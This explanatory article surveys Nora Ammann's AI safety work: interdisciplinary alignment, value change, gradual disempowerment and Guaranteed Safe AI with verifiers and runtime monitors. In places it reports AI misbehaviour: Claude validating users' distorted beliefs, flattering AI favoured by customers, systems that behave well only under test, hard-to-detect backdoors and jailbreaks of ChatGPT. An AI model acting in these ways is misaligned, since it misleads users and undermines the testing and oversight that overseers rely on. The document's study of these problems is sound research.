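# Nora Ammann on Interdisciplinary Alignment, Gradual Disempowerment and Safeguarded AI

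## Who is Nora Ammann, and why does she look to other sciences to understand AI?

Nora Ammann is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. She directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Before that she co-founded and led Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), an organisation that brings neuroscientists, ecologists, philosophers and others into AI safety. It is now called Principles of Intelligence. Most of her work concerns AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want.

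Ammann came to AI work from outside machine learning. Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, an older biography, says her background is in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, and lists her as an affiliate of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague. She had also been a research manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Nora Ammann*, a profile on the research training programme's site. She joined ARIA as a technical specialist, and Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026) still gave her that title on 7 January. In the first half of 2026 she succeeded David "davidad" Dalrymple as programme director, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as recognising that she was in effect already doing the job.

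Much of the work people associate with her has many authors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), on giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, has 17. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas led *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how people could lose influence over society without any AI takeover. The ideas in the rest of this section are mostly Ammann's own, apart from the work of the PIBBSS fellows.

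### The epistemic access problem

Ammann gave the fullest spoken account of her approach in *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview with podcast host Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that followed a grant round in autumn 2023. She made a deliberately plain case for concern, arguing that AI systems are becoming more capable, that people are handing them more consequential decisions, and that nobody knows how to make them reliably do what people want.

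Ammann calls the difficulty of studying that danger the epistemic access problem. Scientists normally learn by testing a hypothesis against the thing itself, and engineers by building something, watching it fail and building it again. Neither method works well on the AI systems that worry her most, because some don't exist yet and others might be so powerful that a failed trial would do real damage. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the same difficulty by comparison with the study of fluids, which is much easier because fluids physically exist.

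Ammann sorts alignment research by how it deals with this. Most technical researchers experiment on existing models, find out how they fail, and try to fix them, an approach she calls tinkering. It assumes that future systems will be similar enough to present ones for the lessons to carry over. If the next important systems work on different principles, many of those lessons will no longer apply.

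Other researchers start from theory. They imagine an agent that reasons perfectly and use decision theory and economics to work out what it would do. Ammann calls this idealisation. A well-known example is the argument that an agent with almost any goal would seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. These researchers assume that very advanced systems will come close to the ideal, or at least that the ideal is a sensible first approximation that later work can correct. The weakness of this method is that they have little to check the approximation against.

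PIBBSS took a less common approach, which Ammann calls studying "intelligence in the wild". Brains, organisms, ecosystems and markets already behave in complicated and effective ways, and scientists can observe them now. For example, a single cell grows into an organised body, and an economy allocates resources, a task Ammann said she would do badly herself. She declined to define "intelligence" strictly because she wants to find out what these processes share before deciding what to call them. The approach assumes that similar principles govern intelligent behaviour in any material and at any scale.

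That is a large assumption, and Ammann put it forward conditionally, saying that insights can transfer to the extent that it is true. Ngo shares the assumption. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work. He calls this his inside view, which is fair because nobody has yet set out these common principles in a form that an experiment on an AI system could refute.

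### What the other sciences could supply

Labenz had planned to ask what AI researchers could "borrow" from other fields. Ammann thought the word was too narrow and gave examples of different kinds of knowledge that might transfer. Some are single facts, such as the size of mammalian brains, which can inform a forecast about AI. Others are models, such as game theory for interactions between several AI agents, or the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal must rely on an agent with different interests. Neuroscientists also have methods for understanding densely connected networks, and decades of experience with which ones fall short.

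She also wants to borrow research practices from other sciences, and gave bioengineering as an example. An organism is too complicated to understand from theory alone, and experimenting on it freely may be unethical. Bioengineers therefore use theory to build simplified models, do most of their engineering on those, and only occasionally check the results on the living organism. An alignment researcher who cannot safely experiment on a powerful system is in much the same position.

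Ammann's more specific example is cancer. A human body contains agents at several levels: cells, tissues and the whole person. Cells usually behave in ways that serve the person, but in cancer some are cut off from the information that coordinates the rest and begin to act against the body. Ammann treats this as a failure of alignment between levels, and calls the general subject hierarchical agency. Evolution and humans are a similar case, since evolution selects for reproduction but has produced creatures with goals of their own. Alignment researchers fear that training for one goal could likewise produce an AI model that pursues another. Game theory describes interactions between players on the same level. Ammann would like a "vertical game theory" to describe interactions between a whole and its parts, though she did not suggest that anyone has one.

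Ammann described a project that began by asking whether agency might be like temperature. People were once unsure whether temperature was one thing or several. It turned out to be a single quantity, and once they learned to measure it, they could compare a furnace with a cup of water on one scale. If agency is similar, a measure like those used in physics could show how agentic a bacterium, a company or a language model is, and researchers would no longer have to argue over the word. But agency may turn out to be a loose name for planning, persistence, self-maintenance and other things that vary separately, in which case no single scale would exist.

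Labenz raised an obvious objection to these examples. He tries to avoid analogies in his own work on current models because he finds that they confuse more often than they help. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, passes information largely in one direction, whereas a body has distinct levels that steer one another and respond to feedback. He asked how anyone can know which parallels to believe.

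Ammann replied that no single analogy is true and that one should always be suspicious of analogies. She recommends using many, because we can be more confident that a system has some feature if several independent perspectives suggest it than if only one does. She also distinguished loose comparisons, which are good for generating hypotheses, from mathematical models, which can help rule a hypothesis out.

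That reply depends mostly on the analogies being independent. Suppose an analogy is twice as likely to suggest that future AI will have some feature when that is true as when it is false. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should move to about 67 per cent after one such analogy and about 89 per cent after three independent ones, because each one doubles the odds. But if all three agree because they share an assumption, the second and third add no evidence, and the figure should stay at about 67 per cent.

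Ammann's natural examples, such as cells, animals and species, are all products of natural selection, and all reproduce and compete for resources. Cancer is dangerous because tumour cells multiply. The parts of a language model do not multiply, so if cell biology, ecology and evolutionary theory all predict conflict between levels, their agreement may reflect natural selection and reveal little about AI. Firms and markets provide a partial check because they arise differently, although they too consist of evolved creatures. Every one of these comparisons also assumes that intelligence follows common principles across materials, so their agreement cannot be evidence for that premise. Testing it requires evidence from outside these comparisons, above all from experiments on AI systems.

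### How far has the problem eased?

Such experiments are much easier to run than they were when Ammann, in the interview, gave GPT-4 as her example of a model to experiment on. AI agents now write software far faster than human engineers, as ARIA notes, and researchers can directly test whether a capable system plans ahead or deceives. PIBBSS has shifted towards what Ammann calls tinkering. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, its organisers' report on that year's programme, records more work on present-day models than in the year before.

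Part of the problem remains, because there is always a next generation of models. In an ARIA interview in November 2025, Dalrymple said he had dropped a planned part of the programme because the trend across the last four or five leading models led him to expect that many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would arrive by default. ARIA later wrote that progress had been faster than it originally projected. These specialists could study every released model, and they still misjudged what was coming. Trial and error also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

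Some effects will not show up in any test of a single model. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that she wanted something like interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, for whole groups of interacting AI agents, and that the field was extremely far from having it. Ecologists study how species share space and food, but it is unclear what would count as space or food for language models that exchange text. She also had not seen any experiment on such groups that changed her mind much. The case for borrowing from other sciences is therefore narrower than it was in 2023. It is strongest for studying populations of AI systems and for defining terms such as "deception" well enough to test for them meaningfully.

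### What PIBBSS fellows have produced

The organisation's main programme is a fellowship of about three months that pairs researchers, who typically have a doctorate or are close to finishing one, with mentors from AI alignment. The first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows, and the organisers judged that six to ten of them made interesting progress on promising research. They also admitted that too little of it reached a form that others could read. Eighteen fellows took part in 2023 and twelve in 2024. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, a call for a new cohort in Cape Town from November 2026, puts the number of alumni at more than 73, some of whom are now at Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK's AI Security Institute.

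The projects differ widely in how much they draw on the fellow's home discipline. In 2023 Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, ran experiments on what groups of language models might do that a single stronger model would not. Gabriel Weil, working on tort law, published a proposal to make AI developers pay for the risks they create, through strict liability and punitive damages. In 2024 Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, examined sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that some features occur together far more often than they would if they were independent, as researchers had commonly assumed they were. Agustín Martínez Suñé combined automated planning with language models to obtain measurable safety guarantees for AI agents, and now works on Safeguarded AI at ARIA.

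Six of the eight mentors who rated the 2024 projects gave the outcome at least seven out of ten, according to the *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*. One called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in its area. The ratings all come from people inside the programme, and there is no comparison with similar researchers who never took part. The ratings support the claim that PIBBSS can attract able people from other fields and that many of them do competent safety research.

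It is harder to tell whether the other fields supply the insight. Clarke's result is a finding about AI models that a machine learning researcher could also have made. A fellow in the 2023 cohort reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience do not transfer one-to-one, and that some may be of no use for interpretability. The organisers also had more success with the natural sciences than with the social sciences. When Labenz asked for an insight simple enough to pass on, Ammann conceded that it was hard to point to clear results.

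### The Value Change Problem

The clearest example in Ammann's own work of applying ideas from another field to AI comes from philosophy. In late 2023 she published a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, and a version for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. If alignment means making AI do what people want, it matters that those wants change and that AI can change them.

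The argument has three premises. The first is that human values are malleable. The second is that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. The third is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and increasingly so as they become more capable and widespread. Ammann concludes that alignment must also include making sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones.

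To support the first premise, Ammann points out that people's values shift over a lifetime and that they are often unsure what they value. She also draws on two philosophers. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, after which a person judges the decision by standards they did not have when they made it. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which someone works towards a value they can so far only dimly grasp. A reader of Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023) commented that polling people at various ages could settle the matter. That is right about the first premise, but a poll could not show which changes were acceptable, and the second premise depends on that distinction.

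Here Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel at first, and he has fallen asleep at a concert. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it too. Both end up with the same new value, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Since loving jazz is harmless, the objection must concern how she came to love it. Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe the process by which a person's values change, much as political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it came to power and how it rules.

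Ammann proposes self-determination as the test. Daniel chose each step and could have slowed down, turned back or stopped. The cult set out to weaken that ability in Elsa. Ammann adds a harder case, Finley, whose love of jazz grows out of the videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps serving. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not seek the change either, and a company's commercial interest shaped which videos appeared. She treats the case as mixed and presents her test as a starting point.

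Finley's case illustrates the danger that AI causes illegitimate change. A recommendation system predicts what people will watch, and its recommendations then alter what they like. If designers reward such a system for accurate predictions, it can score better when people become easier to predict. The opposite danger is that AI blocks changes that people have reason to want. Ammann draws here on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value collapse". Once people spell out a value too explicitly, as a score or a target, they tend to stop asking whether it captures what they cared about. An AI assistant that served a fixed list of preferences could have this effect. If Daniel had used one, it would have recorded his boredom and steered him away from concerts. Designers cannot avoid both dangers by designing the system to leave people's values alone, because any system that people consult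 every day influences them.

One reader tested the proposal in the comments by imagining a pill that pays a million dollars and makes the taker one per cent more like a mass murderer. A person might take it freely and with full information, and would then be a little more willing to take the next, so a series of self-determined steps could lead to an appalling result. The example exposes a gap in Ammann's test, which is whether a person could still change course if they chose to. A change of values also changes the person making that choice, so Elsa, once converted, may not want to leave even if she is free to.

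Another reader made the opposite objection, that some changes might be worth having even though nobody could stop them halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to pause. The reader asked why such a change should be forbidden if both the present person and a wiser future self would approve. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument, but doubted that there is one coherent wiser self to consult, or that anyone could know in advance what it would approve. She accepted that her standard would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful by magic, unless people could somehow opt out. She wrote that she preferred to forgo some good changes because she feared that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse.

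## How could people lose influence over society without an AI takeover?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), which Ammann wrote with five co-authors, describes how companies, governments and individuals could hand work to AI one task at a time, usually for good reasons, until people have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state and cannot win it back. Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, this one doesn't depend on a system that deceives its makers or seizes power. Ammann's essays on value change asked what AI might do to a person's wishes, while this paper asks whether society would go on responding to them.

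*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions serve people partly because people make explicit choices as voters and customers, and partly because institutions need them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some leverage even in a country without elections. The paper also uses "alignment" to mean how well an institution serves people, and argues that much of this depends on the need for human labour and thought. AI that works better or more cheaply removes that need. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty will then lose business to one that doesn't, and governments that compete with one another face similar pressure.

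### Work and ownership

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour receives about 60 per cent. These figures overlap because workers spend their wages. Firms therefore have to make things that ordinary people want and offer work that people are willing to do. If AI does most of the work, households lose the wages that pay for their spending, and more of the economy can consist of AI-run firms supplying one another. Automation may also reinforce itself, because a model can be copied in moments while a person takes years to train, and employers who expect to automate a job have little reason to train anyone for it.

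"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 1,000, while the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. They now receive 100 units and can buy more than before, but they are relatively disempowered because they direct 10 per cent of the economy instead of 60. If their share fell further, to 1 per cent, they would receive only 10 units, and AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer secure what they need to live.

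However, Tom Davidson points out in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people also get income from the capital they own. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Davidson accepts that this would leave most of the wealth with a small number of people, but that is different from everyone losing power.

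Kulveit has replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that they may have little control over income that is nominally theirs. British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings lost their powers through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Davidson also notes that the paper gives little reason to expect that AI systems would come to own capital. The economic argument alone gives more reason to expect extreme inequality than to expect everyone to be disempowered.

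### Culture and the state

The argument about culture is more original. Until now ideas have needed people to carry them, so a doctrine that led all its followers to starve would disappear with them. If AI systems produce, select and respond to most cultural material, even ideas that are bad for people can spread among those systems. Davidson calls this a great point but objects that people with money would still decide which culture to pay for, and that others would copy those who were visibly doing well. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want. Anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money already influence the opinions of billionaires.

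A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In what political scientists call a "rentier state", the government lives mainly on income from oil or another resource, so it can ignore its citizens or buy them off. Many rentier states are undemocratic. Ammann and her co-authors expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI profits. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. But Norway, like every state so far, still needs its citizens to work.

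The state depends on people for more than taxes. Even a dictator relies on soldiers and police who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that check. If AI systems also draft, interpret and apply laws too complicated for a person to understand, citizens may keep their legal rights but be unable to use them.

Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would lose power, since they have every reason to prevent it. Kulveit thinks this overstates leaders' control over their institutions. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up just approving what the systems produce. If the systems serve a president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which is the concentration of power that Davidson predicts. Most citizens would lose their influence in both cases, but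 limits on what leaders may do with AI would help much more against a dictator than against an institution that nobody really controls.

### Why one institution may not correct another

A government could replace the wages people lose to AI by taxing AI companies and paying every adult a monthly income. This may work well for a time, but people would then depend on a government that needs nothing from them, whereas an employer pays wages because it needs the work. If the government later cut the payment, people could not usefully strike. They could still vote, but the companies that provide the tax revenue could also spend money on lobbying and on shaping what voters believe.

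The same connections could also keep things stable, since votes and incomes can each help people protect the other. Much depends on timing, because citizens have bargaining power to demand a legal share of AI profits while employers and armies still need them. If they wait until they are no longer needed, they may have to rely on goodwill.

### Would aligned AI prevent it?

If each person had an AI system that did what they wanted, they could ask it whether they were about to lose their influence and what to do about it. One of the paper's authors called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Davidson relies on it heavily. He expects that leaders with truthful AI advisers would foresee the danger, and that a gradual process would give everyone time to respond. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme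 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

People can still struggle to act together when AI gives them good advice. If AI advisers recommend a treaty to slow a dangerous race and half the governments ignore them, the race continues. People may also prefer not to hear the advice. Davidson himself describes a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so the firms invest less in honesty. Some people insist on truthful systems, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, and their share of wealth and influence shrinks.

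The AI in that story does not seek power, but it isn't fully aligned with its users' interests either. Kulveit says the argument works if "aligned" means roughly doing what the developer wants, but fails if it means doing what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson would worry much less even under the weaker definition. They disagree about how much a merely obedient AI would protect people from competition and from their own short-term preferences.

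### From lost jobs to lost power

Another common complaint is that the route from unemployment to permanent loss of power is too vague. Chin (2025) tries to diagram it in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. In the diagram, capable AI is widely adopted and displaces people from paid work, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. Chin concludes that early intervention would be hard because society wants capable AI, so most of the protection has to come from managing how AI enters the economy and from meeting people's needs. The diagram covers one scenario and gives no probabilities. It also doesn't explain why owners and governments would let people go without, which is the step Davidson disputes.

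Chin cites as a precedent the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion of US share value. The crash illustrates how automation that takes years to spread can fail suddenly, but the market rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is poor evidence for a loss that people cannot reverse.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a different mechanism. Once AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, so institutions cut it to save time and money. Nobody is then able to contest the results. This explains why careful officials might remove human judgement without wanting to disempower anyone. The mechanism is still a hypothesis about institutions that do not yet exist.

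### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out society's reaction. He examines it together with a similar 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both treat technology as if it moved under its own momentum. He says that in both, feedback loops only make matters worse, the public stays passive, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. Jedlička thinks the history of technology makes this unlikely.

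Jedlička first argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore change politics long before AI can do most jobs. People also organise against technology that threatens their work. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters contested the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines them opposing a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology.

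The outcome also depends on institutions. Early decisions can have lasting effects, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did on the width of railway tracks, and the choice between open and closed AI models may too. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems, so AI will spread through them at different speeds. Personal relationships with AI could increase or reduce support for it, since some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent systems that seem to limit their freedom.

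Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of transformative AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment, their response could keep it from coming true, though he does not claim that it will. He acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also says his list of mechanisms is not a method for predicting which will prevail.

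This is a good argument that people's influence would not decline smoothly, but a weaker argument that they would keep it. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and they acted when employers and the army still needed people. Attachment to AI and early technical choices could make disempowerment faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* briefly mentions revolt and assumes that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Jedlička's mechanisms therefore matter most in the years before such forces exist.

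### What the authors propose

Ammann and her co-authors suggest four kinds of response. The first is to measure human influence, for example by tracking how much economic activity and how many government decisions AI handles. The second is to limit AI's influence directly, by requiring humans to make important decisions or by taxing AI revenue. Such limits cost money, so a country that adopts them when others don't may fall behind.

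The third response is to strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI tools that help people reason and bargain. The fourth is research into how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems could remain responsive to human interests. This response is the least developed, and it is close to Ammann's earlier interest in groups of interacting AI agents. "Gradual Disempowerment" states that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

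### What researchers have measured

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone is not enough, since a city's residents depend on their water company but may still be able to replace its management.

Much of the recent work proposes things to measure. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a four-part index of human influence over culture: who produces it, who selects what others see, how much social time people spend with one another, and how varied AI-generated culture is. The score for the last part is highest when AI output is as varied as human culture, so a varied culture could get a perfect score on that part even if no person had any say in it.

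*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by the goals they might pursue, the options they have and the likely consequences. This measure leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which matters a great deal for voting and striking. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

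The most substantial data come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* studies "situational disempowerment", in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might submit an AI-written public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count in itself, so a driver who relies on GPS is no less empowered for being unable to navigate by the stars.

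One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Since it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, most ratings concern the potential for disempowerment. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, often because Claude agreed with claims of persecution or a divine mission. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720)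 and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent (about 270), typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The cause is unclear. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. This lends some support to Davidson's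 scenario of customers who prefer flattering AI, and suggests that people do not always notice when AI misleads them.

These results are evidence that some people rely on AI in ways that harm them and that the pattern may be growing, but not that society is losing control for good. The researchers suggest the two could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone and produce work that departs from what those people value, but the study did not test this. Evidence of irreversible loss would have to come from institutions, such as a government department that tried to return decisions to human staff and found that it no longer could. Researchers would need to follow the same institutions for years, and this study did not follow even individual users across conversations.

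## Can an AI system come with a mathematical safety guarantee?

People could lose influence to AI systems that work as their makers intend, but AI could also do great harm by malfunctioning or pursuing the wrong goal. To prevent such failures, Ammann and 16 co-authors propose extending formal verification, a computer science method for proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. If the proposal works, an AI system that runs a power grid could come with a proven limit on its chance of causing a blackout.

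### What a proof covers

Programmers usually look for mistakes by testing. A program that sorts lists can pass a thousand tests and still fail on the next list. Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof that the program returns the same items in the right order for every possible list. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the result as mathematical certainty within a given model, and warns that the guarantee is only as good as that model. The sorting proof, for example, assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly.

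Finding a proof can take a great deal of expert work, but checking one is mechanical. A program of a few hundred lines can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Engineers can therefore safely accept a proof that passes this check, even if it came from an AI system they distrust. ARIA wrote in a 2026 funding call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", a line quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

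### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI (GSAI) as a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Under this proposal, the specification should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally decided through collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate what could go wrong.

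One of the paper's simpler examples is an AI system that translates old software from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier accepts it only with a proof that it meets the specification. Nobody has to understand how the language model works, because the proof is about the translated program.

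A world model is essential when the harm happens outside the computer, since a command to open a valve may be harmless or deadly depending on what is in the pipe. The paper's most ambitious example is an AI system that designs geoengineering schemes and proves that they would stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, which would require a trustworthy model of both.

Engineers can build the components to different standards. The weakest world model in the paper's ranking is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Human experts fully audit the better ones, and the most rigorous come with a proof that they are consistent with the laws of physics. A single system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the looser model can allow for a range of behaviour, and the verifier must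 show that the system is safe across that whole range.

### Why the authors want more than testing

AI companies now rely mainly on testing, including "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Testing finds real faults, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing its trigger.

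Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Testers would need about three million faultless miles to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one per million miles. Even then, the result would hold only if conditions stayed the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. An advanced AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

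The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. The comparison supports the case for theory, though AI systems are harder to model than bridges and, unlike bridges, can adapt to being inspected. The authors still want testing as part of a portfolio of methods, but they object to relying on it alone when a failure could be catastrophic.

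### How strong is the guarantee?

A guarantee need not be a promise that nothing will go wrong. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which she wrote within a year of the paper, Ammann distinguishes three kinds:

- A yes-or-no proof settles whether a statement is true, such as that two parts of a machine never run at the same time.
- A proven bound limits a probability, for example by showing that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent.
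- A convergence proof shows that an estimate will approach the right answer as the computer does more work. The estimate at any given moment may still be wrong, because the computer may not yet have come across a rare kind of failure.

Suppose engineers have proven that a controller has at most a 1 per cent chance of letting a machine overheat in any one period. Adding the bounds for 100 periods gives an upper limit of 100 per cent on the chance that the machine overheats at least once, which is useless because no probability can be higher. If they can prove a bound of 0.01 per cent per period, the chance over 100 periods is at most 1 per cent.

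A long guarantee therefore needs a very small bound for each period, and small bounds are hard to prove far ahead because uncertainty about the machine's state grows over time. Engineers can instead verify the controller for the next short period, measure the machine's temperature, and then verify the controller for the period after that. If the new check fails, the machine shuts down or enters a safe mode. Each proof is easier because it starts from a fresh measurement, but the risks from separate periods still add up.

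These figures also assume that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, that is about 90 per cent. Even a flawless proof would then leave up to a 10 per cent chance of failure, much more than the 1 per cent in the overheating example. Beyond some point, engineers gain more from improving the model than from strengthening the proof.

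They can also use a runtime monitor to watch for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor compares the machine's readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. Ammann describes a design that also uses the backup to reduce what engineers have to prove. Suppose the machine suffers damage at 90 degrees, and engineers have proven that a backup controller can always prevent this by cutting the power while the temperature is below 80. They then only have to check that the AI controller's next couple of steps will keep the machine below 80 degrees, and switch to the backup if they can't confirm that. They don't have to prove that the AI controller is safe indefinitely.

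This approach replaces a hard proof about an AI controller with an easier one about a simple device. It works only if there is a safe state to fall back on. Cutting the power protects a single machine, but for an electricity grid it would be the disaster the controller is meant to prevent.

### "A model is not the world"

In her reply to critics, written on her own behalf, Ammann argued that GSAI deserves serious investment, though it may fail and would not solve every problem with AI. She was responding mainly to two critics. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the approach will not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in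 the portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers overclaim.

Hatfield-Dodds first points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that GSAI checks the model's proposals before they take effect and does not try to verify the model itself.

His second objection is harder to answer. He thinks proving that an AI system is safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the world model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that GSAI at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. That helps an auditor find a mistake, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

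Dickson illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal flaws would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

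Dickson expects biology to be much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify that a DNA sequence is unlikely to be useful for causing harm, but Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data to start a simulation of a whole body. A Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

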